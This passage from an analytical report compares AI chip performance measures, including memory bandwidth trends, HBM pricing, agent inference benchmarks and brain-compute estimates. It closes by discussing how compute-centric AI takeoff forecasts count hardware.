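Fugaku, which dates from 2020, came seventh on Linpack but second on HPCG. El Capitan has more than five times Fugaku's peak arithmetic speed but only about 1.4 times its total memory bandwidth, and is 9% faster on HPCG. The roofline model predicts most of this. Fugaku's processors have a machine balance of about 3.3 FLOP per byte in 64-bit arithmetic, which limits HPCG to about 5% of peak. El Capitan's have a balance of about 12, which limits it to 1.4%. Each machine achieves roughly half its limit.

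Neither Linpack nor HPCG is a good proxy for AI performance, since both use 64-bit numbers. But the choice between them matters, because the supercomputer El Capitan is about a hundred times faster on Linpack than on HPCG.

### Comparing computers with the brain

Some forecasts of AI progress estimate when computers will match the human brain, usually by comparing the two in FLOP/s. In 2015 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, proposed comparing communication instead. It used TEPS, the measure behind the Graph500 ranking of supercomputers. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes TEPS as reflecting both interconnect and computational performance. In the Graph500 test, a computer explores a huge random network by following its connections. This requires little arithmetic but a lot of unpredictable memory access and traffic between chips.

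AI Impacts treated each signal that crosses a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as one traversed edge. It multiplied 180 to 320 trillion synapses by 0.1 to 2 signals per second and got 18 to 640 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS). The leading machine of the time, IBM's Sequoia, reached 23 trillion. At about $0.26 per hour for a billion TEPS, matching the brain's estimated TEPS would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that the cost would fall below $100 an hour within 7 to 14 years, assuming TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years.

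The price of TEPS appears to have fallen much more slowly than AI Impacts expected. In November 2025, a cluster of 8,192 H100s led the Graph500 list with 410 trillion TEPS, which is within the range for the brain. At $2 per hour for each H100, a billion TEPS costs about $0.04 per hour, or one sixth to one seventh of the 2015 price. Matching the brain would cost roughly $700 to $26,000 per hour. The comparison with 2015 is rough, because the new figure is the rental price of one cluster and the old one is an estimate based on supercomputers, but a sevenfold fall is far short of the several-hundredfold fall that AI Impacts expected.

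Several objections apply to using TEPS in this way. The brain has fixed wiring, so it doesn't have to look up where to send a signal, whereas a computer searching a random network does. Neurons also process the signals they receive, which TEPS doesn't measure. Better software can raise a computer's score without faster communication, because some search methods skip most of the connections but the benchmark still counts them. Finally, an AI system might not need the brain's pattern of communication.

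Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, focuses on FLOP/s and treats memory and memory bandwidth as additional requirements. One of his methods multiplies 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic signals per second by 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Drawing on several methods, he concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is unlikely to be needed.

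Carlsmith also discusses a communication method, which estimates how much information the brain moves and then how much arithmetic a computer with similar communication would normally be able to do. AI Impacts had made such a conversion using the ratio in supercomputers of the time, about 500 FLOP/s per TEPS, and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives no estimate of his own from this method. One difficulty is that the ratio reflects what is cheap for computer designers to build, and evolution may have faced very different constraints.

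The number of H100s needed to match the brain depends greatly on the measure. In arithmetic, a single H100 (989 TFLOP/s) roughly matches Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In TEPS, matching the brain takes between 360 and 13,000 H100s at the speed of the 2025 record. A computer that stored one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would need the memory of 1,250 H100s. It would do only 1 to 100 FLOP for each byte it read, far below an H100's machine balance, so memory bandwidth would limit its speed.

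This doesn't show that brain-level AI needs a thousand chips. A language model doesn't imitate individual synapses, and Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, about a hundredth of the number of synapses in the example. Batching also spreads the cost of storing and reading those weights over many users. But a forecaster who works out when the brain's FLOP/s will become affordable assumes that memory and links will add little to the cost.

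### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed a measure specifically for running AI models, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip could serve at the same time. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, reports that each modelled request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the KV cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The index's inputs are arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, the speed of links between chips and support for short number formats.

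This workload is typical of an agent late in a long task, when it returns to a conversation after running a command. The cache already holds more than 99% of the tokens, so the chip avoids most of the prefill and the load falls mainly on memory. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of token supply treated all input as new.

One GB300, a Blackwell chip that NVIDIA sells in racks of 72, equals 8 H200s on the index. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that it equals about 25 H100s, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast as an H100's. These figures imply that an H200 equals about three H100s, even though the two have identical arithmetic units.

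Faster memory can't be the whole explanation. A GB300 has 1.7 times the H200's memory bandwidth and twice its memory capacity, so a ratio of 8 exceeds the improvement in either. A simplified calculation helps to explain how this can happen. It looks only at memory capacity and leaves out the index's other inputs:

requests per chip = (total memory − weights) / (cache per request × number of chips)

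DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and a cache of 70 KB per token, so a request with 262,000 tokens needs about 18 GB.

| System | Bits per weight | Memory left for caches | Requests per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 4 | 304 GB | 2.1 |
| 8 H200s | 8 | 457 GB | 3.1 |
| 8 H200s | 4 | 792 GB | 5.4 |
| 8 B300s | 4 | 1,968 GB | 13.4 |
| 72 GB300s | 4 | 20,400 GB | 15.4 |

With 8-bit weights on the H200s and 4-bit weights on the GB300s, a GB300 holds five times as many requests as an H200. The weights take up 59% of the H200 server's memory but less than 2% of the rack's. The memory needed for weights also explains why an H200 can be worth several H100s. With 4-bit weights, the H200's extra memory leaves 2.6 times as much space for caches, and with 8-bit weights the model wouldn't fit on eight H100s.

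The number format also affects arithmetic speed. Blackwell chips have units for 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks. NVIDIA gives a dense 4-bit peak of about 15,000 TFLOP/s for the GB300, 7.6 times the H200's 8-bit peak. Part of the gap between the index and FLOP/s may therefore come from measuring FLOP/s at 8 bits.

According to Nexithon Technologies, the index rates a GB300 in a 72-chip rack at 1.9 times a B300 in an eight-chip server, although both use the same generation of silicon. In the capacity calculation, the larger group is only 15% better. The rest of the difference probably comes from speed. In a rack, each chip reads only 1/72 of the weights per step instead of 1/8, and tokens can reach experts on other chips over NVLink instead of the slower server network.

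### Growth in agentic capacity, and how far to trust it

Li combined the index with Epoch AI's data on chip sales and estimated that the total capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold for agents and 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The 90% interval for agents, 4.2 to 5.1, covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies had shipped, but not about whether the modelled workload is the right one.

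NVIDIA's Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. By mid-2026 they provided about 73% of agentic capacity but only 50% of peak arithmetic, or 2.7 times as much agentic capacity per unit of arithmetic as all other chips combined. Google's TPU v7 provided another 14% of agentic capacity.

Growth will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth in the total. The next hardware generation also brings a smaller gain on the index: Epoch AI expects one VR200, from NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, to equal about 2.2 GB300s. (Whether such uneven steps make the trend less smooth is a separate question.)

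The index estimates potential and does not account for how mature a chip's software is. When Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, GB300s achieved only about half the predicted throughput. This shortfall affects comparisons less if other chips fall short by a similar proportion. But if older chips with better-tuned software reached 70% of their predicted throughput, for example, a GB300 would be worth 5.7 H200s instead of 8. The check covered only one chip and one model, so it can't rule this out.

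The long context also favours chips with a lot of memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents vary widely in how much arithmetic they need relative to memory bandwidth and capacity, depending on the task and the model. It therefore argues for a mix of hardware. An index built on one workload can't show which chip is best for every workload.

### Measuring agents on real systems

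Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that runs real software on real chips. It replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns, in which agents fixed problems in public code. Inputs average 27,000 tokens, much shorter than the contexts in Epoch AI's index, and range from about 5,000 to 131,000. The test increases the number of simultaneous agents until the system misses a speed target. The easiest target requires three quarters of requests to run at 20 tokens per second or more, and 95% to receive their first token within 10 seconds.

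In a post about the first results, NVIDIA claims that GB300 racks serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s when running DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its table actually gives a slightly higher ratio: 61,400 agents per megawatt against 2,600, or about 24 times. Per chip, the figures are 57.5 and 1.4, or about 41 times. The ratio per megawatt is lower because each GB300 drew about 0.94 kilowatts and each H200 about 0.54. (NVIDIA's table uses a target of 30 tokens per second, which doesn't match any of the targets Artificial Analysis lists, so the two may describe different versions of the test.)

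| Measure | One GB300 relative to one H200 |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity | 2.0 |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 2.5 |
| Inference Performance Index | 8 |
| AA-AgentPerf, agents per megawatt | about 24 |
| AA-AgentPerf, agents per chip | about 41 |

The index's 8 and NVIDIA's 20 don't contradict each other. The index estimates requests per chip without accounting for software maturity, while NVIDIA's figure measures agents per unit of power and reflects the software each system ran. The fairest comparison is between 8 and 41, since both are per chip, but the models, context lengths and speed targets still differ.

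Software probably explains much of the remaining gap. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 configuration and warns that it may have more room for improvement. Artificial Analysis also saw better configurations for DeepSeek V4 Pro appear almost daily. The measured ratio could therefore shrink considerably without any change in hardware. The power figures cover only the GPUs and their memory, not networking, CPUs or cooling.

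NVIDIA attributes the gain to both hardware and software. The rack's links let software spread a model's experts over 72 chips, which allows larger batches for each expert. The chips calculate with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, and the software overlaps this arithmetic with communication. NVIDIA doesn't measure these contributions separately, and they depend on each other. For example, spreading the experts over 72 chips would work badly without fast links.

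Other tests show that the value of fast links depends on the workload. In the throughput results in NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, GB300 racks running DeepSeek R1 generated about 8,700 tokens per second per chip, and an eight-chip B300 server generated about 8,800. For Llama 3.1 405B, the racks generated about 10% more per chip than the server. Both results are well below the 1.9-fold advantage in Epoch AI's index, probably because the tests didn't involve such long cached conversations.

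Storage outside the chip can also matter. Nexithon Technologies reports a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, in which eight B300s served 512 coding sessions. When the caches were kept only in HBM, 60% of prefill went into recalculating context the system had already processed. Adding shared flash storage for the caches raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold, although the chips' FLOP/s and memory bandwidth stayed the same. WEKA has an interest in this result, but it is plausible, since recalculating a long context takes far more work than reading its cache from storage.

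Any such comparison must also hold the speed each user gets constant. In another benchmark that Nexithon Technologies describes, a Vera Rubin system generated 48,929 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, but each request received 32 tokens per second and often waited several seconds for its first token. With five requests, each received 161 tokens per second, but total output fell to 804 tokens per second.

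SemiAnalysis runs a similar benchmark, AgentX, described in its *About InferenceX*. The benchmark keeps a fixed number of coding sessions running, including sessions that start further agents, and preserves the recorded pauses between turns. Besides speed, SemiAnalysis reports the energy and cost per token, which makes the results more useful for economic forecasts than a count of agents per chip. In the NVIDIA blog post *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*, Eassa uses SemiAnalysis' data to claim up to 50 times better performance and up to 35 times lower costs for agents. Like the 20-fold figure, these are maximum gains under favourable conditions, so multiplying the world's stock of chips by them would greatly overstate its capacity.

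## Steady growth or generational steps in memory bandwidth

People who call hardware progress smooth can mean that its average growth rate stays the same, that each product is only slightly better than the last, that products lie close to a trend line, or that one can predict the next product. Progress can be smooth in one of these senses but not in another. If memory bandwidth doubled every second January, its average growth rate would be steady and easy to predict, but each step would be large. If it rose by a few percent a month at a rate that drifted unpredictably, the steps would be small, but a ten-year forecast could be far off.

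### The leading chips since 2016

The table lists manufacturers' specifications and the year each chip became available. The Rubin figures are the ones NVIDIA currently lists, which are lower than those it announced in January 2026. Link speeds count both directions.

| Chip | Year | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Dense 16-bit TFLOP/s | Machine balance | Scale-up link (GB/s) | Chips linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
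| NVIDIA P100 | 2016 | HBM2 | 0.73 | 21 | 29 | 160 | 8 |
| NVIDIA V100 | 2017 | HBM2 | 0.90 | 125 | 139 | 300 | 8 (16 from 2018) |
| NVIDIA A100, 40 GB | 2020 | HBM2 | 1.56 | 312 | 201 | 600 | 8 |
| NVIDIA A100, 80 GB | 2020 | HBM2E | 2.04 | 312 | 153 | 600 | 8 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | HBM3 | 3.35 | 989 | 295 | 900 | 8 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 2024 | HBM3E | 4.8 | 989 | 206 | 900 | 8 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2024 | HBM3E | 8.0 | 2,500 | 313 | 1,800 | 72 |
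| NVIDIA GB300 | 2025 | HBM3E | 8.0 | 2,500 | 313 | 1,800 | 72 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | HBM4 | 19.2 | 4,000 | 208 | 3,000 | 72 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | HBM3 | 5.3 | 1,307 | 247 | 896 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | HBM3E | 8.0 | 2,500 | 313 | 1,075 | 8 |
| Google TPU v4 | 2021 | HBM2 | 1.23 | 275 | 224 | 600 | 4,096 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2025 | HBM3E | 7.4 | 2,307 | 313 | 1,200 | 9,216 |

(The B200 figures are for the 72-chip rack. In eight-chip servers, its arithmetic peak is 2,250 TFLOP/s. Google connects each TPU directly to a few neighbours instead of through switches, so its counts of linked chips are not fully comparable with NVIDIA's.)

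Bandwidth grew more steadily than arithmetic throughput in this list. It rose in seven of the eight steps between NVIDIA chips, by factors of 1.2 to 2.4, while arithmetic throughput rose in five, by factors of 1.6 to almost 6. Exponential trends fitted to the nine NVIDIA chips give growth of about 35% a year for bandwidth and 58% for arithmetic throughput. The typical (root-mean-square) deviation from the trend is about 24% for bandwidth and 43% for arithmetic throughput. Most of the extra scatter in arithmetic throughput comes from the arrival of tensor cores in 2017 and from the H200, which has the same arithmetic units as the H100.

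However, average bandwidth growth rose from about 26% a year between the P100 and the end of 2020 to about 48% a year from then until Rubin. Growth in arithmetic throughput slowed over the same two periods, from about 82% to 56% a year.

Rubin's bandwidth was also hard to predict. In March 2025, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* reported a planned 13 TB/s, which matches an extrapolation of the growth from the P100 to the B200. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* reported an increase to 20.5 TB/s later that year. In January 2026 NVIDIA raised the figure again to about 22 TB/s, which TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* attributed to competition from AMD's MI455X. Memory suppliers then struggled to reach the required speed, and Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* put early shipments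 at closer to 20 TB/s. Compared with that, the first figure was about a third too low and the January figure about 10% too high.

These revisions narrow the gap between Rubin's arithmetic throughput and its memory bandwidth. With 13 TB/s, its machine balance at 16 bits would have been 308 FLOP per byte, about the same as Blackwell's. With 19.2 TB/s it is 208, well below the H100's 295.

Since 2022, machine balance at 16 bits has fallen with the H200, risen with Blackwell and fallen again with Rubin. But NVIDIA put most of Rubin's new arithmetic into shorter formats, and Rubin's dense 8-bit peak of 17,500 TFLOP/s is about 3.5 times Blackwell's. At 8 bits, the balance fell from about 590 FLOP per byte on the H100 to 412 on the H200, then rose to 625 on Blackwell and 911 on Rubin. Developers who have moved to 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for most of V3's training, therefore still face a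 widening gap between arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth.

The choice of number format also explains why published comparisons differ so much. The blog post *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) quotes NVIDIA's claim of a 1.6- to 5-fold gain in FLOP/s over the GB300 rack. The 1.6-fold figure matches the dense 16-bit figures, while the 5-fold figure relies on a 4-bit peak of 50,000 TFLOP/s, which NVIDIA's current specifications label as sparse.

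### Where the steps come from

The bandwidth of a chip with HBM is the product of three numbers:

bandwidth in bytes per second = stacks × data lines per stack × bits per second per line / 8

| Chip | Stacks | Data lines per stack | Billion bits per second per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 4 | 1,024 | 1.4 |
| A100, 40 GB | 5 | 1,024 | 2.4 |
| H100 | 5 | 1,024 | 5.2 |
| H200 | 6 | 1,024 | 6.3 |
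| B200 | 8 | 1,024 | 7.8 |
| Rubin | 8 | 2,048 | 9.4 |

Memory makers can raise the speed of each line a little at a time, but they can only add whole stacks. The B200 raised bandwidth by two thirds over the H200 without a new generation of HBM, and more than half of that gain came from two extra stacks.

HBM4, the sixth generation of HBM, doubled the number of data lines, which had not changed since the first generation. This accounts for most of Rubin's gain, and faster lines contributed a factor of 1.2. The industry standard for HBM4 specifies only 8 billion bits per second per line, which would give about 16 TB/s with eight stacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD’s MI450, report claims*, NVIDIA asked its suppliers for 10 billion.

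Manufacturers can't double the lines often, because doing so makes the memory harder to build. *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025), from the market research firm TrendForce, explains that the extra connections enlarge each memory chip. TrendForce expected HBM4 to cost over 30% more than its predecessor at launch, compared with a premium of about 20% for HBM3E.

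### What makes the steps smaller in practice

Chip makers often put newer memory on an existing processor. The 80 GB A100 and the H200 are examples, and each split one large step in bandwidth into two smaller ones. Without them, bandwidth would have risen 2.2-fold from the 40 GB A100 to the H100, and 2.4-fold from the H100 to the B200.

Competitors release chips at different times, which fills in more of the gaps. AMD's MI250X offered 3.3 TB/s in late 2021, about a year before the H100 reached the same level, and its MI300X and MI325X offered 5.3 and 6 TB/s before the B200 arrived. The bandwidth of the best chip from either AMD or Nvidia never rose more than about 1.6-fold in a single step between 2021 and 2025. More companies are now designing their own chips, including OpenAI, whose inference chip, Jalapeño, was covered by Semafor in June 2026. But competition can't do much to smooth out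 a change in the memory standard, because all of these companies depend on the same three memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

The world's stock of chips changes more gradually than the best chip does. When the H200 replaced the H100, its share of shipments passed through about 25% and 55% on the way from 5% to 85%, by Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The average bandwidth of these shipments would then have risen from 3.4 to 3.7, 4.1 and 4.6 TB/s. A single step of 43% became three quarterly steps of about 10%. The average over all installed chips moved more slowly still. (Some of this smoothness comes from the method, since Epoch AI assumed that the changeover followed an S-shaped curve and fitted the curve to six pieces of evidence.)

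This averaging applies to the number of users the world can serve, but not to a developer who gets the first Rubin racks. It also doesn't apply to the maximum speed of generating a single chain of thought, which depends on the best system available.

### Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts, the research project that proposed comparing computers with the brain in TEPS, has a way to measure how abrupt a jump is. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts the jump into the number of years it would have taken at the previous rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In its example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years. For exponential growth the formula is

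discontinuity in years = ln(new value / old value) / ln(1 + previous annual growth) − years since the old value

AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least 10 years of progress on the earlier trend, and large if it equals at least 100 years. It requires two earlier data points to define a trend. A researcher judges which points to use and whether the trend is linear or exponential. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity robust only if the jump departs clearly from a well-established trend.

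The next table applies the formula to the largest recent steps. It dates Blackwell to the end of 2024, Rubin to autumn 2026, and the GB300 to 15 months after the H200. For agents served, it uses the 8-fold gain per chip in Epoch AI's index and the 41-fold gain in NVIDIA's AA-AgentPerf results.

| Step | Previous trend | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth, B200 to Rubin (2.4-fold) | 23% a year (102 NVIDIA GPUs) | 2.5 years |
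| Same | 32% a year (P100 to B200) | 1.4 years |
| Same | 49% a year (H100 to B200) | 0.5 years |
| NVIDIA chips linked, 16 to 72 | Linear, 4 more chips a year (2016 to 2018) | 7.5 years |
| Same | Exponential, doubling every two years | None (2 years late) |
| Agents per chip, H200 to GB300, index (8-fold) | 90% a year (H100 to H200 on the index) | 2 years |
| Same | 23% a year (bandwidth as a stand-in) | 9 years |
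| Agents per chip, H200 to GB300, AA-AgentPerf (41-fold) | 90% a year | 4.5 years |
| Same | 23% a year | 17 years |

Rubin's increase in bandwidth amounts to far less than ten years of progress on any of the three trends, partly because a measure that already grows quickly needs a very large jump to pass this test. At 32% growth a year, Rubin would have needed 27 times the B200's bandwidth to count as a substantial discontinuity. A much smaller jump could still change which applications are affordable.

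For linked chips, the answer depends almost entirely on which earlier systems are counted. NVIDIA's standard servers had eight linked chips from 2016 until Blackwell. That flat trend would never have reached 72, so the step is infinitely large when measured in years of earlier growth. If the 16-chip server of 2018 is included, the step equals either 7.5 years of growth or none, depending on the shape of the trend curve. If Google's systems count, 72 was not a record, since Google had linked 4,096 TPUs by 2021.

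Product names can also create apparent jumps. NVIDIA first called the Rubin rack NVL144, and TweakTown described it as a far larger system than the earlier 72-chip racks. The Rubin rack also had 72 chips. The new name counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, and NVIDIA later went back to NVL72, as Lockwood notes.

The gain in agents served is the only step in the table that can pass the ten-year mark, and the evidence for it is weak. The first results from Artificial Analysis include no NVIDIA generation before the H200, so the gain has to be compared with a trend from another source. Part of the 41-fold gain also comes from software tuning. None of the steps in the table would count as a robust discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

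### Chips that keep models in on-chip memory

A real break from the trend would more likely come from a different kind of memory. Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer and fills much of the area with on-chip memory. Its first chip, in 2019, had 18 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 9,000 TB/s, 10,000 times that of the V100. At the growth rate from the P100 to the V100, that jump equals more than 50 years of progress. The wafer has about 57 times the V100's silicon area, but even per unit of area the jump equals about 30 years.

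Yet this did not make language models cheaper to run by 30 years' worth of progress, because the gain in bandwidth came with a loss of capacity. The first Cerebras wafer held about as much data as one V100, whose processor used only a small fraction of the silicon. The current wafer, the WSE-3, holds 44 GB. The earlier example of 50 users with long contexts fits on eight H100s but would need 14 of these wafers, or more than 2,600 of Groq's first-generation chips, which hold 230 MB each.

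The speed that users get is a fairer measure than bandwidth. Erdil calculated that top speed rose 45% from the V100 to the H100. At that rate, even Groq's two- to threefold lead over the fastest service on NVIDIA chips equals roughly 8 to 14 years of progress. The comparison is loose, since Erdil's speeds are theoretical and Groq's was measured, but it suggests that breaks from the trend are most likely in single-user speed. That speed had been improving so slowly that a modest gain equals many years of progress.

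NVIDIA has since acquired Groq's technology and now sells racks of Groq 3 chips to work alongside Rubin. It projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for models with a trillion weights, but this is a seller's figure for a favourable case. Combining the two chips is a way around the capacity problem, because the operator can keep large amounts of data in Rubin's HBM and use Groq's on-chip memory where speed matters most.

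### DRAM stacked under the processor

In 2026, the start-up d-Matrix presented Raptor, a chip with up to four layers of DRAM directly underneath the processor. The design is close to Ma and Patterson's proposal to stack the two vertically. Data travels a few micrometres up instead of sideways through the edge of the chip. HotHardware reports that d-Matrix claims about 20 times HBM's bandwidth per unit of area and 13.5 times less energy per gigabyte moved. At 32% a year, a 20-fold gain would equal between 10 and 11 years of progress, right at AI Impacts' threshold.

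Raptor also loses capacity, though much less than chips that use only on-chip memory. Each card has 32 GB, so a system of 72 cards has 2.3 TB, compared with 20.7 TB in a Rubin rack. d-Matrix says Raptor can generate about 1,000 tokens per second per user with a model of three trillion weights and a context of a million tokens. At 4 bits per weight, that model takes up 1.5 TB. If its cache were as compact as DeepSeek-V3's, at 70 KB per token, the remaining 0.8 TB would hold the caches of about 11 such users, compared with more than 270 in a Rubin rack.

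The system might therefore serve a few users very quickly at a high cost per user, a tradeoff operators can already make with existing chips. d-Matrix has shipped earlier products, but it had not demonstrated Raptor live when it made these claims, and nobody has tested the claims independently.

### HBM prices in 2026 and 2027

More bandwidth per chip doesn't necessarily mean more bandwidth per dollar. The price of ordinary server memory rose sharply in 2026, and in August TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast an increase of about 270% for the year. HBM prices did not rise immediately, because HBM makers negotiate them a year at a time. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) describes a dip in HBM's average price in 2026 and a sharp rise in 2027.

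The delay gave memory makers a reason to demand higher prices for HBM. By the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of ordinary server memory brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). Both come from the same factories, so buyers of HBM have to outbid buyers of ordinary memory. HBM also needs three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory for the same number of bits.

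In November, TrendForce forecast that the average price of HBM would rise 122% in 2027, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit. It expected HBM4 to reach $3 to $5.50, up from at least $2.05 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). UBS expected a smaller average rise of about 79%, according to TrendForce (2026). *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (The Tribune, 2026) gives a current price of roughly $1.50 for HBM3E.

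A GB300 and a Rubin chip both have 288 GB (2,304 gigabits) of HBM, so we can compare their bandwidth per dollar of memory.

| Chip and memory price | Cost of the memory | Bandwidth per dollar of memory |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, HBM3E at $1.50 | $3,500 | 2.3 GB/s |
| Rubin, HBM4 at $2.05 (2026) | $4,700 | 4.1 GB/s |
| Rubin, HBM4 at $3.00 (2027, low) | $6,900 | 2.8 GB/s |
| Rubin, HBM4 at $5.50 (2027, high) | $12,700 | 1.5 GB/s |

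Rubin gets 2.4 times as much bandwidth as the GB300 from the same number of gigabits, so the gain in bandwidth per dollar disappears if HBM4 costs 2.4 times as much as HBM3E did, or $3.60 per gigabit. That price is within TrendForce's range for 2027. At the top of the range, a dollar of memory would buy a third less bandwidth than it did in a GB300.

Buyers pay for the whole chip, though, and memory is only part of its price. NVIDIA reportedly plans to raise server prices by more than 15% in early 2027. A 15% increase on an unchanged product would cut bandwidth per dollar by 13%, cancelling almost two years of progress at the long-run rate of 7.8% a year. A buyer who moves from Blackwell to Rubin would still get more bandwidth per dollar unless a Rubin chip costs more than 2.4 times as much. Bandwidth per dollar is therefore likely to fall for a given product in 2027, but less likely to fall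 between generations.

Chip designers are also looking for ways to use less memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that NVIDIA is considering stacks with eight layers of DRAM instead of twelve for Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor, though it has not settled the design. Every stack needs a base layer, and with fewer DRAM layers its cost is spread over fewer gigabits. TrendForce expects eight-layer stacks to cost 10% to 20% more per gigabit, according to 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026).

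Such a stack would have two thirds of the capacity of a twelve-layer one and cost 73% to 80% as much. It would have the same number of data lines, so if they also ran at the same speed, a dollar of memory would buy 25% to 36% more bandwidth but 9% to 17% less capacity. In this way, a memory shortage could raise bandwidth per dollar while making it harder to serve users with long contexts.

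## How compute-based takeoff models count hardware

Several well-known AI forecasts use hardware as their main input, and some also model takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Most of these forecasts measure hardware by how much arithmetic it can do, and use that figure to estimate both how large a model developers can train and how many copies of it they can run. The measure suits training, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of the number of copies.

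### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when developers will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes her framework as treating compute, measured in FLOP, as a key bottleneck. Cotra multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar to estimate how much compute developers can afford, and adjusts for better algorithms.

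According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra assumes that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold improvement. She also assumes that chips achieve about a third of their peak speed, which is close to what Meta reported for training Llama 3.1.

Interconnect appears only in the price projection. Cotra sketches how FLOP per dollar could rise 144-fold in about 20 years: a factor of 3 from better transistors, 6 from designing chips for deep learning, and 2 from each of three economic effects, such as economies of scale. The factor of 6 includes faster interconnect and shorter number formats, so the projection has no separate estimate of whether interconnect will keep up with processing speed.

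Cotra bases her estimate of model size on the human brain. Her central estimate for a transformative model is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second (a second of work at human speed), ten times her central estimate for the brain. The brain estimate draws on Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, discussed earlier. Cotra's formula for training compute includes FLOP per subjective second, the number of weights and the length of the tasks, but not bandwidth.

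Her central model has about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights. Five H100s have enough peak 8-bit arithmetic to run one copy at human speed, but they can't hold the weights, which take 3,750 H100s to store at 8 bits. This matters little to a company that runs many copies, because the copies can share one set of weights, and 3,750 H100s have enough peak arithmetic for about 740 copies.

Speed could be a bigger problem. Cotra expects, in a footnote, that training on very long tasks would require thousands of forward passes per second to avoid taking too long. (A forward pass is one run through the model, which produces one token in a language model.) If each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, and a model has 100 layers with two multiplications each, a forward pass takes at least 1.8 milliseconds. That limits the model to about 550 passes per second, whatever the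 price of a FLOP.

### Davidson's chain from spending to automated tasks

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) builds on Cotra's report. Davidson asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His hardware measure is effective compute, which combines the number of operations with the quality of the algorithms. He guesses that training the second kind of AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, and the median time between the two in his simulations is about three years.

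The model works roughly as follows:

1. Spending on chips multiplied by FLOP per dollar gives the available hardware operations.
2. Multiplying these by software efficiency gives effective compute.
3. Developers use part of the effective compute for the largest training run. Comparing that run with the training requirement for each task gives the share of tasks AI can automate.
4. Dividing the compute available for running AI by the runtime requirement, the compute one AI worker needs, gives the number of AI workers.
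5. These AI workers add to economic output and to research on chips and software, which raises the quantities in the first two steps.

In this chain, the models count a chip by its FLOP, and neither component of effective compute represents memory bandwidth or interconnect separately. They therefore use the same measure for training in the third step and for running copies in the fourth, although the two use hardware very differently.

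### GATE

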